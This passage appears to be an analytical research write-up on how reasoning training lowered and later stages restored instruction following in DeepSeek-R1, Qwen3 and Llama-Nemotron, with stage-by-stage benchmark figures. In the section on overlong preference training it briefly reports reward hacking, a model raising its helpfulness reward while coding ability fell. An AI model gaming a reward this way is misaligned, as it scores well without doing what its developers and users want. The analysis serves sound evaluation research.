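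DeepSeek mentions mathematics, competitive programming and simple sums as sources for these examples, but not requests with word limits or required keywords. The examples probably raised the IFEval score by teaching the model to give a proper answer after its reasoning, which let it use abilities that the base model already had. Some of the improvement may also come from Dev1 learning to imitate answers written by V3, which scores 86.1 on the same test.

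This result contrasts with Huan and colleagues' experiment, in which SFT on mathematics solutions sharply lowered a base model's IFEval score. Dev1's training was similarly narrow, but its score rose. The small number of updates may be part of the reason. Huan and colleagues' model also started 10 points higher than V3-Base, so its score had further to fall. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

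DeepSeek also says that Dev1 lost some reasoning ability, because its AIME score is 18.9 points below R1-Zero's. That comparison has the same problem. The base model scored 15.6% on AIME at the start of R1-Zero's RL training. Relative to the base model, the cold-start examples improved both mathematics and instruction following.

### Reasoning RL after the cold start

Dev2 is Dev1 after one further stage, reasoning RL, so their scores give a direct before-and-after comparison. The AIME score rose by 15 points. The IFEval score rose by 0.3, which is far less than the sampling error. Of the two preference benchmarks, Arena-Hard fell by 3.8 points and AlpacaEval rose by 5.7. This is the best evidence from DeepSeek that reasoning RL can greatly improve a very large model at mathematics without lowering its IFEval score.

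Yet RL with nearly the same reward produced R1-Zero's 12-point deficit when applied directly to the same base model. Dev1 already wrote full answers when RL began and may have continued to do so. DeepSeek had also added the language-consistency reward. The run must also have been shorter, because all of R1's training, including the final RL stage, took about 41,000 GPU-hours, roughly 40% of what R1-Zero used. Any of these could account for the difference, and DeepSeek didn't vary them one at a time.

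If the answer-writing habit is what mattered, a small SFT stage before reasoning RL can prevent a loss that developers would otherwise need to repair. It would take very little compute compared with the RL.

### Starting again with mixed data

For Dev3, DeepSeek assembled 804,745 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning problems, mostly mathematics and code, with solutions that Dev2 generated and DeepSeek filtered for correctness and readability. The rest covered writing, factual questions, translation, role-play and similar tasks, and came partly from V3's instruction training data. These general examples make up 22% of the total but only about 6% of the tokens, because they are much shorter.

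Dev3 scores 78.1 on IFEval, 19.5 points above the base model and 6.1 above Dev2. Dev2 and Dev3 start from the same base, but Dev2 was trained with a small SFT stage followed by RL, and Dev3 with a single large SFT stage, so the 6.1-point difference doesn't show the effect of adding general data to Dev2. Still, Dev3 also beats Dev2 on AIME, so SFT on many reasoning traces doesn't have to weaken instruction following. The heavy losses in the previous section came from training on mathematics or code alone.

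The general examples may have helped through their reasoning as well as their answers. For some of these tasks, DeepSeek had V3 write out its thinking before it replied, and human annotators checked the result. DeepSeek reports that such traces helped the model interpret requests more precisely, partly by drawing attention to format constraints. In one published example, the user wants a short poem that ends with the words "was tentacles all along". The reasoning restates this requirement at the start and returns to it while planning the stanzas, and the poem ends as requested. The restated requirement resembles the reminder that Fu and colleagues inserted before the answer, except that here the model learns to write it. DeepSeek reports no comparison of scores with and without these traces.

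After SFT on this mixture, the model still followed instructions less well than conventionally instruction-tuned models. Dev3 scores 8 points lower than V3 on IFEval, and the distilled models, which DeepSeek trained on the same data, also trail their instruction-tuned counterparts.

### The rewards in the last stage

The final RL stage continued from Dev3 and raised IFEval by another 5.2 points, which is more than sampling error would easily produce. It ran for 1,700 steps. DeepSeek added the three parts of the reward together:

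- For reasoning problems, fixed rules check whether the answer is correct and whether the tags are in place.
- For general requests, a reward model scores the response, and a rule again checks the format.
- A language reward measures the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language.

Each general request came from either a helpfulness set or a safety set, and each set had its own reward model. The safety reward model scored the whole response, including the reasoning. The helpfulness reward model scored only the text after the reasoning, so that training for helpfulness would interfere less with how DeepSeek-R1 reasons.

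DeepSeek used the general requests and preference rewards only in the last 400 steps. If it kept the earlier batch size of 32 questions, those steps covered at most 12,800 questions, some of them reasoning problems. DeepSeek published no scores from step 1,300, just before it added the general data, so it is unclear whether the IFEval gain came with the preference rewards or during the 1,300 steps of reasoning RL before them. The preference rewards are the better guess, because the score stayed flat between Dev1 and Dev2.

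DeepSeek credits R1's IFEval result to instruction-following data in the last SFT and RL stages, but its description of the RL data lists only mathematics, code, science, logic, helpfulness and harmlessness, not instruction following. Any pressure to follow instructions probably came through the helpfulness model, whose training judge had to count following instructions as part of being helpful. A 5-point gain from such an indirect signal is encouraging, because the reward didn't target IFEval's 25 constraint types.

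### How much the Arena-Hard gain means

The Arena-Hard score rose by 16.7 points in the same stage, which appears to be a much larger improvement, but DeepSeek had built the helpfulness reward around that benchmark's judging instructions. To label the reward model's training data, DeepSeek gave V3 the Arena-Hard judging prompt, a request and two candidate responses. V3 had to write its own answer first, then compare the candidates for helpfulness, relevance and concision, and choose one of five verdicts from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". DeepSeek repeated this four times per pair with the order of the responses randomised, averaged the verdicts and kept only pairs with a clear winner. It also balanced the lengths of winning and losing responses across the dataset to keep the reward model from learning to favour long answers.

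The benchmark uses the same wording to compare responses, and in both cases the judge gets only the text after the reasoning. The last stage thus trained R1 to score well on a reward model that was trained using Arena-Hard's criteria. The gain may still be real. The benchmark uses a different judge, GPT-4 Turbo, and DeepSeek took its training requests from open datasets and consenting users. A response that is more helpful and concise by these criteria may well be better for a person too. But the score of 92.3 measures something close to the training objective, so it is a poor guide to how well R1 follows instructions in general.

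AlpacaEval provides a partial check because its judging prompt is different and much shorter. R1 gained 25.5 points there, so the improvement extends beyond Arena-Hard's wording. But the judge is again a language model choosing the response it prefers, and R1 could have learned a style that such judges favor. The last stage closed about two-thirds of the gap between the previous score and 100 on both preference benchmarks, and about a quarter of it on IFEval, which a program scores.

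On 24 January 2025, soon after its release, R1 shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini model in a Chatbot Arena ranking based on human votes and adjusted for length and formatting. People evidently liked R1's answers, but Dev3 never appeared on Chatbot Arena, so we can't tell from the ranking how much the last stage contributed to that appeal.

The comparison with V3 follows the same pattern. R1 beats V3 by 6.8 points on Arena-Hard and 17.6 on AlpacaEval but scores 2.8 points lower on IFEval. The IFEval gap is less than two standard errors, so the two models may meet the benchmark's constraints equally well. DeepSeek itself says V3 has a relative advantage in following instructions. At best, the longer recipe brought R1's instruction following to about the level that conventional training had already reached from the same base model.

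### When preference training runs too long

DeepSeek limited the preference rewards to 400 steps because it had seen reward hacking, its term for a model exploiting flaws in the reward to score well without doing what people want. In its example, the helpfulness reward rose during training while the model got worse at Codeforces programming problems. The plot, in the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), covers about 700 steps. Its axis for the share of Codeforces problems solved runs from 28% to 36%, so the decline was at most a few points.

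The plot shows that optimising for preferences can reduce reasoning ability. It is weaker evidence of reward hacking, because performance on code could also fall if the model forgot some of its coding ability while training on other tasks. Human ratings of the responses would help separate the two explanations, but DeepSeek doesn't report any for this run. It also doesn't plot IFEval scores, so we can't tell from this experiment whether longer preference training would have improved instruction following further or started to reduce it.

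A program that counts words is harder to exploit than a reward model. Similarly, DeepSeek considers rule-based rewards reliable enough for long RL runs. For tasks without such a rule, it relies on supervised data and only a few hundred steps of RL.

### Instructions that R1 still handled badly

DeepSeek lists several weaknesses in the finished model that its IFEval score of 83.3 does not reflect. R1 was worse than existing models at structured output, such as data in a fixed format for another program to read. IFEval barely tests this, since valid JSON is only one of its constraint types. DeepSeek gives no figures for the weakness, but expected to fix it in the next version because it thought an RL task for structured output would be easy to build.

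R1 was also sensitive to the form of the prompt. Few-shot prompting, or including worked examples in the request, consistently made its results worse. DeepSeek therefore removed the examples from several benchmark prompts, and it advises users to describe the problem and the output format directly. But some users give their instructions through examples, such as by showing a model three finished entries and asking for a fourth in the same style.

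R1 might also answer in English when the user wrote in a language other than English or Chinese. Most of its SFT examples were single exchanges, and DeepSeek warns that this may limit how well it handles multi-turn conversations. The distilled models, which learned from the same examples, did poorly on the multi-turn prompts of Multi-IF.

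## What did mode fusion and general RL each add in Qwen3?

With thinking switched on, Qwen3-32B scored 73.0 on IFEval after reasoning RL, 78.4 after mode fusion and 85.0 after general RL. Alibaba trained the same weights through every stage, whereas DeepSeek went back to the base model partway through making R1, so each gain in Qwen3 measures what one stage added. However, Alibaba published no score from before reasoning training, so we can't tell whether the model had ever lost any of its ability to follow instructions.

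### What the model had practised before fusion

When fusion began, Qwen3-32B had seen almost no everyday requests since pretraining. Alibaba filtered the problems for the cold-start SFT with an earlier model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. It removed problems without an easily checked answer, including requests for general writing, and problems the earlier model could solve without reasoning. QwQ-32B wrote the solutions, and Alibaba kept this stage short to leave more room for improvement during RL. In the largest Qwen3 model (235 billion parameters), 170 steps of reasoning RL then raised the AIME 2024 score from 70.1 to 85.1.

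QwQ-32B scores 83.9 on IFEval, about 11 points more than Qwen3-32B scored after reasoning RL. Imitating QwQ's solutions to technical problems evidently didn't pass on all of QwQ's ability to follow instructions.

### How mode fusion works

According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the thinking examples for mode fusion come from the reasoning-trained model. Alibaba sampled new responses from the model to the cold-start problems and kept the ones that passed its filters. The aim was to add a new mode without weakening the reasoning the model had just learned.

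Chen and colleagues found that training a model on its own answers, collected only once, didn't prevent heavy forgetting. But their examples came from a new task, while Alibaba's thinking examples gave the model more practice in the mathematics and coding skills that Alibaba wanted to protect.

The non-thinking examples cover a much wider range: coding, mathematics, instruction following, multilingual tasks, creative writing, question answering and role-play. Alibaba assessed the responses against automatically generated checklists and added more translation tasks to improve performance in languages with little training data. Alibaba doesn't say how many examples are in either set.

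The examples also train the model to follow the mode flags, /think and /no_think. Some thinking examples have no flag, which makes thinking the default. In longer conversations, Alibaba inserted several flags at random, with each response following the most recent one. If a user turns thinking off in the first message and back on in the third, the model should answer the first two messages directly and reason before answering the third.

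Fusion also enabled the model to answer from unfinished reasoning, which Alibaba hadn't trained it to do. A developer can stop the reasoning at a chosen length and insert a sentence telling the model to answer now. Alibaba's explanation is that the model had learned to answer both with and without a full reasoning trace.

### How general RL works

In general RL, each task has its own scoring criteria. The instruction-following tasks cover requirements on content, format, length and structured output. Other tasks reward the model for obeying the thinking flags, keeping its reasoning separate from its answer, calling tools correctly, writing responses that people prefer, and answering accurately from retrieved documents.

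Alibaba considers well-designed fixed rules precise enough to prevent reward hacking. When a task has a reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct grades the response, which avoids rejecting correct answers that are worded or formatted differently from the reference. A reward model trained on human preferences scores responses to open-ended requests.

Qwen3's recipe differs from DeepSeek's mainly in rewarding instruction following directly. DeepSeek's seems to have encouraged it mostly through a general helpfulness score. Alibaba doesn't list the constraint types it used or say how much of the training went to each task.

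### The scores after each stage

Alibaba tested Qwen3-32B after each of the last three stages. IFEval scores are strict prompt-level, and asterisks mark Alibaba's in-house tests.

| Test | Thinking, after reasoning RL | Thinking, after fusion | Thinking, after general RL | Non-thinking, after fusion | Non-thinking, after general RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 78.4 | 83.2 |
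| Multi-IF | 61.4 | 64.6 | 73.0 | 65.2 | 70.7 |
| LengthCtrl* | 62.6 | 70.6 | 73.5 | 84.9 | 87.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 92.8 |
| BFCL v3 (tool calling) | 69.0 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 61.5 | 63.0 |
| ToolUse* | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 | 73.2 | 86.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 28.5 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 31.1 | 31.3 |

On IFEval in thinking mode, fusion added 5.4 points and general RL added 6.6, for a total of 12. Both gains exceed the 3.4 points or so that chance could easily produce. General RL produced most of the gain on Multi-IF (8.4 of 11.6 points). Fusion produced most of the gain on LengthCtrl (8.0 of 10.9), which measures how closely a model's creative writing matches a requested length.

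The fusion gain in thinking mode is surprising because all the thinking examples used cold-start problems, and Alibaba had filtered requests for general writing out of those. The model's training in following everyday instructions therefore came from examples without reasoning. Most likely, it learned the skill from direct answers and could also use it after a reasoning trace. The transfer looks complete on IFEval, since both modes scored 78.4 after fusion.

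Length control transferred only partly. After fusion, the model scored 84.9 on LengthCtrl without thinking and 70.6 with it. General RL rewarded the model for meeting length requirements, but the gap between modes narrowed only from 14.3 points to 13.8. A long trace between the request and the answer may be part of the cause, as in Fu and colleagues' experiments with mathematics problems. The sampling settings may also contribute. In non-thinking mode, Alibaba applied a strong penalty for reusing words, which could change response length. In thinking mode, it reports using that penalty only for two other writing tests.

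General RL most clearly improved how reliably the model obeys the flags. On ThinkFollow, Alibaba's in-house test of conversations with randomly placed flags, the score rose from 88.7 after mode fusion to 98.9 after general RL. If the test counts individual switches, the model went from missing about one in nine to about one in ninety.

### The cost in mathematics and code

Over the two stages, Qwen3-32B lost 2.4 points on AIME 2024 and 2.7 on LiveCodeBench in thinking mode. Alibaba suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised ability on hard problems. Alibaba accepted the loss to make the model more versatile.

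The loss on AIME is too small to establish such a trade-off. Alibaba averaged 64 attempts at each question, which removes most of the luck in individual attempts, but the test has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. A different set of 30 could easily have shown no loss. LiveCodeBench fell at both steps, which makes a real decline in coding somewhat more plausible. Still, Qwen3-32B gained 12 points on IFEval and lost fewer than 3 on either test. This forgetting is very mild compared with the losses of 20 points or more that narrow SFT caused in other models.

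### Was it fusion, or the new examples?

Fusion taught the model to answer without reasoning and also added examples of instruction following, creative writing and other general tasks. The stage comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes. To separate them, Alibaba could have written reasoning traces for the same general requests and trained a version that always reasons before answering. If that version also reached 78.4 on IFEval, the new examples would explain the improvement.

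QwQ-32B allows a rough version of this comparison because it is a dedicated reasoning model of the same size. It scores 83.9 on IFEval, 1.1 points below the finished Qwen3-32B, which is well within the noise. A model therefore doesn't need a non-thinking mode to score in the mid-80s. Qwen3-32B has a larger lead on Multi-IF (73.0 to 68.3), but the two models differ in pretraining and many other ways.

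Alibaba's smaller models show that a model can also learn this from a teacher. Alibaba trained them in two steps instead of putting them through all four stages. Each small model first trained on a larger model's responses in both modes. It then wrote its own responses, and training moved its probability for each token towards the larger model's. This second step is on-policy, like RL, but it gives the model feedback on every token instead of one reward for the whole response.

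Qwen3-8B, trained this way, scores 85.0 on IFEval with thinking and 83.0 without, almost the same as Qwen3-32B. DeepSeek's distilled models, which had no such second step and learned from a different mixture of examples, did much worse. On Multi-IF, Qwen3-8B scores 71.2, more than double the score of DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter version. Alibaba's published comparison of this method with RL covers mathematics, code and general knowledge but not instruction following, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the on-policy step.

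### How close the tests are to the rewards

General RL rewarded instruction following, which IFEval measures, so a higher IFEval score is expected. The gain shows that the training worked on tasks very similar to those it rewarded, but not whether the model also got better at following instructions that weren't rewarded.

The gain in tool use from general RL varied widely between two tests. In thinking mode, the score rose by 15.1 points on ToolUse, Alibaba's in-house test, but by only 1.9 on BFCL, a public benchmark of tool calling. The tests measure different things. ToolUse covers recognising what the user wants and using the correct format, and Alibaba trained the model on both kinds of skill. But Alibaba also used its in-house tests to monitor the model during development, which can lead a developer to make choices that happen to suit those tests. Outsiders can't check the content or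 size of ToolUse, LengthCtrl or ThinkFollow, or calculate error bars for their scores.

The gains on IFEval and Multi-IF are more convincing because these benchmarks are public. Rewarding a requirement doesn't guarantee a large gain on a benchmark that tests it. Length was among the rewarded requirements, but LengthCtrl improved by less than 3 points in each mode.

Preference scores again moved differently from constraint scores. In non-thinking mode, Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter flagship scores 96.1 on Arena-Hard, far ahead of GPT-4o at 85.3 and DeepSeek-V3 at 85.5. But its IFEval score of 83.2 is the lowest of the five models Alibaba compared, which include GPT-4o at 86.5 and Alibaba's older Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct at 84.1. Even after both later stages, the flagship with thinking on scores only 83.4 on IFEval, essentially the same as R1 and 9 points below OpenAI's o1.

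### Did Qwen3-32B have anything to recover?

The earliest available IFEval score for Qwen3-32B is 73.0, measured after reasoning RL. Alibaba didn't report one for the base model or for the checkpoint between cold-start SFT and reasoning RL.

Evidence from related models conflicts. Huan and colleagues measured 69.2 for Qwen3-14B-Base, a smaller model from the same family. If the 32-billion-parameter base model was similar, it followed instructions slightly better after reasoning training than before, so the later stages had no loss to reverse.

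Qwen3-32B can also be compared with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, because Alibaba considers their base models about equally capable. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 84.1 after ordinary instruction training. Using that as the starting score gives a recovery fraction of (85.0 − 73.0)/(84.1 − 73.0), or about 1.1. But Qwen3-32B had never been through that training, so, as with R1 and V3, we can conclude only that the longer training process ended at about the same level as conventional training.

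On the present evidence, the 12 points look more like instruction training that came late than a repair.

### Why Alibaba split the modes in July 2025

Three months after releasing Qwen3, Alibaba stopped combining the two modes. In a statement quoted by the cloud company Nebius (2025), the Qwen team said it had talked with the community and would train separate models "so we can get the best quality possible". Willison (2025), a software blogger, lists four resulting releases between 21 and 30 July: an instruct model and a thinking model at each of two sizes.

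Lin, a former technical lead of the team, gives a fuller explanation in *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, writing that the hard part of merging was the data. Users of an instruct model want short, direct, correctly formatted answers, often for large batches of repetitive tasks such as labelling or extracting data. A thinking model needs to use tokens to explore alternatives. Lin argues that without careful curation, a merged model's thinking becomes bloated and indecisive, while its direct answers become less reliable and more expensive. Lin concedes that the team "did not get everything right" in balancing the merger against the quality and diversity of its data.

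Many customers also still wanted cheap, fast and easily steered answers for batch work, and a merged model had no obvious benefit for them. The decision was therefore partly commercial and doesn't by itself show that fusion had harmed instruction following.

The Qwen team publishes a short document, called a model card, with each model. The cards show gains over the April versions for both the instruct and thinking versions of the larger model, but a mixed result for the smaller instruct model.

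| Model and mode | IFEval, combined model | IFEval, separate model | Multi-IF, combined model | Multi-IF, separate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235B, non-thinking | 83.2 | 88.7 | 70.2 | 77.5 |
| 235B, thinking | 83.4 | 87.8 | 71.9 | 80.6 |
| 30B, non-thinking | 83.7 | 84.7 | 70.8 | 67.9 |

The larger model's IFEval gains of 5.5 and 4.4 points are too big to attribute to chance, but the 30-billion-parameter instruct model gained only 1.0 point on IFEval and lost 2.9 on Multi-IF. The thinking model of the same size scored 88.9 on IFEval in a later Qwen model card, 2.4 points above the combined model. If merging the modes had held back instruction following, separating them should have helped more consistently.

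Alibaba had also changed much more than the modes. The larger instruct model's score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rose from 12.2 to 54.3, which dropping a thinking mode could hardly explain. Its score on AIME 2025 rose from 24.7 to 70.3 without a separate reasoning block. It was probably working through the problems in its visible output, for which the team recommends allowing up to 16,384 tokens. It had apparently learned a good deal of reasoning, and its IFEval score also rose.

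The larger thinking model also improved in both areas, with its AIME 2025 score rising from 81.5 to 92.3. In April, Alibaba had accepted weaker mathematics in exchange for versatility, but by July it had found training that improved mathematics and instruction following together. Alibaba hasn't published a fair test of the split, which would require training one combined model and two separate ones on the same data with the same total compute.

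### A return to one model

Alibaba kept the modes apart for about half a year. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek, who?* reported that Qwen3-Next came out in September 2025 as separate instruct and thinking models. In January 2026, Alibaba released the flagship Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which Song describes as a reasoning model in *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max-Thinking, targets top-tier AI reasoning performance*.

Alibaba recombined the two modes in Qwen3.5, which it announced on 16 February 2026. The model thinks by default, but developers can turn this off to get a direct answer, according to the model card reproduced in AlphaNeural's *Qwen3.5 9B*. The research firm SemiAnalysis notes that users can no longer switch modes by typing /think or /no_think into a message, as they could with Qwen3. Developers now choose the mode in their settings, so the model doesn't have to track flags across a conversation.

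Qwen3.5 has both thinking and non-thinking modes and still scores high on IFEval. The 27-billion-parameter version reached 95.0, according to Qwen, and a 397-billion-parameter version reached 92.6, according to Alibaba Cloud. Even the four-billion-parameter version scored 89.8, compared with 81.9 for its Qwen3 predecessor in thinking mode. These scores show that a model with both modes can match or beat Alibaba's separate models on this benchmark, which counts against the idea that combining the modes limited Qwen3. They don't show that merging helps, because Qwen3.5 also differs from Qwen3 in architecture and training data.

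Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released in August 2026, keeps the single-model design. Thinking is again on by default, and the Qwen card lists low, medium and extra high reasoning effort, with extra high as the default. This is closer to what Lin says the team wanted at the start of 2025: adjustable effort and, ideally, a model that could determine how long to think.

For instruction following, the card lists an IFBench score of 79.5, up from 69.1 for Qwen3.6-27B, but no IFEval score. It has no separate figure for non-thinking mode, so we can't tell whether the two modes still differ as much as Qwen3-32B's did on the length test.

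## How much did Llama-Nemotron win back with a reward for following instructions?

On IFEval with thinking on, the three Llama-Nemotron models recovered between 72% and 95% of what they had lost. NVIDIA started from models that Meta had already trained to follow instructions, so these models, unlike R1 and Qwen3, have scores from before the loss. The recovery took little training. But for the two larger models, NVIDIA rewarded the same kinds of constraint that IFEval checks. It had also compressed both models, which may account for part of the loss.

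### Three models, three routes

Nano has 8 billion parameters and keeps the architecture of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model it was built from. Super (49 billion) and Ultra (253 billion) are compressed versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, respectively. To compress them, NVIDIA trained more efficient replacements for the parts of each layer, then searched for the combination that best preserved quality within speed and memory limits. It trained the resulting models to imitate the original models, using 40 billion tokens for Super and 65 billion for Ultra, and gave Ultra another 88 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining.

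The next stage was SFT, for which *Llama-Nemotron* describes 33 million examples. Mathematics and code make up 97% of them, and only 56,339 (0.17%) are about following instructions. DeepSeek-R1 generated the responses for "detailed thinking on", and ordinary instruction-tuned models generated most of those for "detailed thinking off". Almost 90% of the examples are direct answers. NVIDIA trained Nano in three rounds, first on reasoning traces alone, then on a mixture of both modes, and finally on a smaller blend of chat, instruction following and tool calls. It trained Super and Ultra on both modes together. The technical report says Super trained on the full set, but a developer blog post by NVIDIA (2025) gives a figure of about 4 million examples, so Super's exact mixture is uncertain.

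Only Ultra then went through reasoning RL. NVIDIA's early experiments had suggested that smaller models gain more from imitating a teacher.

Super and Ultra both had a short IF-RL stage. NVIDIA generated prompts with one to ten constraints each and scored responses with a checker like IFEval's to produce the reward. The algorithm compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt, as in DeepSeek's reasoning RL. NVIDIA doesn't say whether a response that met nine of ten constraints earned partial credit. The stage ran for fewer than 120 steps with 128 prompts per step, so it used about 15,000 prompts at most.

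RLHF came last, with 1,000 steps for Super and 30 for Ultra. Nano had no IF-RL. Instead, NVIDIA gave it two rounds of preference training on its own responses, with up to 400 steps per round. The first round was meant to improve control of the thinking switch, and the second to improve instruction following.

### The recovery fractions

All the scores below are strict instruction-level accuracy on IFEval, as NVIDIA reports them.

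| | Llama parent | After SFT, thinking on | Final, thinking on | Recovered | After SFT, thinking off | Final, thinking off | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 81.8 | 69.9 | 79.3 | 79% | 69.9 | 82.1 | 103% |
| Super | 92.1 | 81.9 | 89.2 | 72% | 83.0 | 89.0 | 66% |
| Ultra | 89.2 | 83.2 | 88.9 | 95% | 79.4 | 89.5 | 103% |

For Super with thinking on, the calculation is (89.2 − 81.9)/(92.1 − 81.9), or 7.3 points regained out of 10.2.

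The gains of 5.7 to 9.4 points with thinking on are too large to attribute to chance, but the fractions of the loss recovered are much less certain. If each score has the sampling error of 541 independent prompts, the standard error is about 16 percentage points for Super's fraction, 19 for Nano's and 31 for Ultra's, which is the least certain because Ultra lost the least. The published figures are therefore too imprecise to establish that Ultra recovered a larger fraction than Super.

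There is also some doubt about which scores were measured with thinking on. Ultra's model card, NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra-253B-v1*, lists 88.85 with thinking off and 89.45 with it on, the reverse of the technical report. Ultra's recovery with thinking on would be 104% on those figures. Super's card, NVIDIA's *Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1*, also disagrees with the report, listing 89.2 as the score with thinking off. Swapping Super's two final scores would lower its recovery with thinking on only to 70%.

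A model can have a high recovery fraction and still have a modest score. NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B-v1*, the model card for the smallest model, also reports a prompt-level accuracy of 71.9% with thinking on. Qwen3-8B, which is the same size, scores 85.0% on that measure.

### SFT caused a loss in both modes

NVIDIA attributes the drop to SFT on reasoning data, and the order of the stages supports this. Nano and Super never had reasoning RL, and Ultra's SFT score was measured before its reasoning RL.

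The parent models have no thinking mode, so the scores with thinking off are the fairer comparison. After SFT, these scores were lower than the parents' by 11.9 points for Nano, 9.1 for Super and 9.8 for Ultra. The models answer directly in this mode, so a long trace between the request and the answer can't explain the losses. The narrow data is a more likely cause, since most of the examples were direct solutions to mathematics and coding problems. This fits Huan and colleagues' result for SFT on non-thinking solutions. Super's score fell even though, according to the blog post, NVIDIA put significant effort into instruction following with thinking off during its SFT.

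The repair didn't reduce Super's measured reasoning ability. Between SFT and the final model, its thinking-on score rose from 93.2 to 96.6 on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and from 63.8 to 66.7 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. NVIDIA reports that IF-RL itself improved reasoning benchmarks. Nano's results were mixed. It gained one point on MATH500 but lost 4.5 on half of the 2025 AIME, a set of only 15 problems. Neither model shows the broad decline that Alibaba suspected in Qwen3 after its general stages.

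### Is the starting score the right one?

Compression may have changed Super's and Ultra's IFEval scores before SFT began.

Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024), in *Puzzle*, tested the compressed Super model before its reasoning training. It had lost less than a point on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but 5.9 points on Arena-Hard, where it scored 65.8 against its parent's 71.7. Ultra seems to have come through compression better. Bercovich, Dabbah and colleagues (2025), in *FFN Fusion*, report an Arena-Hard score of 71.8 for the compressed model, compared with the 66.2 that NVIDIA lists for its parent, although they measured this before the extra 88 billion tokens of pretraining. Neither paper gives an IFEval score. Instruction following may be especially vulnerable to compression: *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* 

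(2026), a report on compressing a newer NVIDIA model, finds its largest losses on some instruction-following and agentic tests.

If the compressed Super model scored 89 on IFEval before SFT, then SFT lowered its score by 7.1 points, and the final score of 89.2 was a full recovery. For Ultra, outsiders could measure the score before SFT directly, because NVIDIA released the compressed model from that stage.

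Compression probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Nano lost 11.9 points without compression. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek made from Super's parent without compressing it, scores 85.1 in NVIDIA's table, 7.0 points below the parent. Super fell 3.2 points further, perhaps because of compression or because DeepSeek's data included more general examples.

Super's starting score may also be on a different scale. NVIDIA lists it as 92.1, the same figure its *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* page reproduces from Meta. Meta's scores average prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy under strict and loose scoring, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That average is usually lower than strict instruction-level accuracy, by 2.3 points for GPT-4. If NVIDIA copied Meta's number and the comparable score is 1 or 2 points higher, Super recovered only 60 to 65% of its loss. NVIDIA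 probably measured the other two parents itself, since its figures for them differ slightly from Meta's.

NVIDIA published IFEval scores only for the SFT and final checkpoints. For Ultra, three training stages separate the two, and reasoning RL could have lowered the score further before IF-RL raised it. NVIDIA also started Ultra's RL from an earlier SFT checkpoint than its best one, because RL worked better from there. It doesn't say which of these two checkpoints the published SFT scores come from.

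### Preference training pulled the other way

RLHF raised Super's Arena-Hard score from 69.1 to 88.1. It also improved the model's scores on every other benchmark NVIDIA used except IFEval, even though neither the prompts nor the reward model targeted mathematics, code, science or tool calling. NVIDIA suspects that RLHF helped the model make better use of its existing knowledge.

NVIDIA found that training for either IFEval or Arena-Hard could lower the score on the other. A possible reason is that a reward model trained on preferences doesn't count words or keywords exactly, so it may favour a fuller answer that breaks a limit. NVIDIA doesn't publish how much Super's IFEval score changed during RLHF, but *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a later NVIDIA report, records falls of about 20 points at that stage in two smaller models.

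To balance the two goals, NVIDIA merged checkpoints of Super. Merging combines the weights of two or more trained models, often by averaging them, and needs no further training. Different proportions produce different candidate models, and NVIDIA chose one from the Pareto frontier. A candidate is on the frontier if every other candidate that beats it on one score does worse on the other. For example, a candidate with 89 on IFEval and 88 on Arena-Hard rules out one with 87 on both, but not one with 91 on IFEval and 80 on Arena-Hard.

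The merged model scored 88.3 on Arena-Hard, so it kept the whole gain from RLHF. Its IFEval score of 89.2 is harder to interpret without the scores of the models that were merged. According to Super's model card, NVIDIA merged the final SFT and RLHF checkpoints. If the SFT checkpoint was the one that scored 81.9, it was a strange choice for raising IFEval. Perhaps "SFT" here loosely means a checkpoint that had already been through IF-RL.

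Choosing a model by its benchmark scores also slightly inflates those scores, because the chosen candidate may have been lucky on those particular prompts. The effect is probably small here, but it applies to both scores NVIDIA was trying to balance.

According to the technical report, merging gave mixed results elsewhere, so NVIDIA used it only for Super. According to Nano's card, NVIDIA merged that model too, but the statement repeats the wording of Super's card and may be a copying error. NVIDIA used merging again for Super's successor, whose final version combines several RL and preference-trained checkpoints, according to Microsoft's *Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B v1.5 NIM microservice*.

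Without merging, Ultra scored 87.0 on Arena-Hard and nearly matched its parent's IFEval score. Its RLHF stage was far shorter than Super's, so it may have done less damage for merging to offset. But NVIDIA also used a different algorithm for Ultra's RLHF, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of steps.

### Training on IFEval's own constraint types

*Nemotron-Cascade* reuses the instruction-following prompts from Llama-Nemotron and describes their constraints as derived from IFEval's list. NVIDIA therefore trained Super and Ultra on the same types of constraint it then tested them on. The prompts were new, so the models couldn't memorise answers, and they combined up to ten constraints, which is harder than IFEval's maximum of three. Still, a gain on IFEval after this training may not extend to other types of constraint. IF-RL could have restored Ultra's ability to count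 words and add postscripts without restoring its ability to avoid the passive voice on request, and its recovery fraction would still be 95%.

Ultra scores only 38% on IFBench, a harder test with different constraint types, according to figures from the testing company Artificial Analysis in Opper's *Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra 253B v1*. Measuring how much Ultra recovered would also require IFBench scores for the parent and the SFT checkpoint. Outsiders can test the parent and the finished model because their weights are public, but NVIDIA didn't release the SFT checkpoints, so the score from the low point would still be missing.

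## Which reward does the restoring, and does later reasoning RL undo it?

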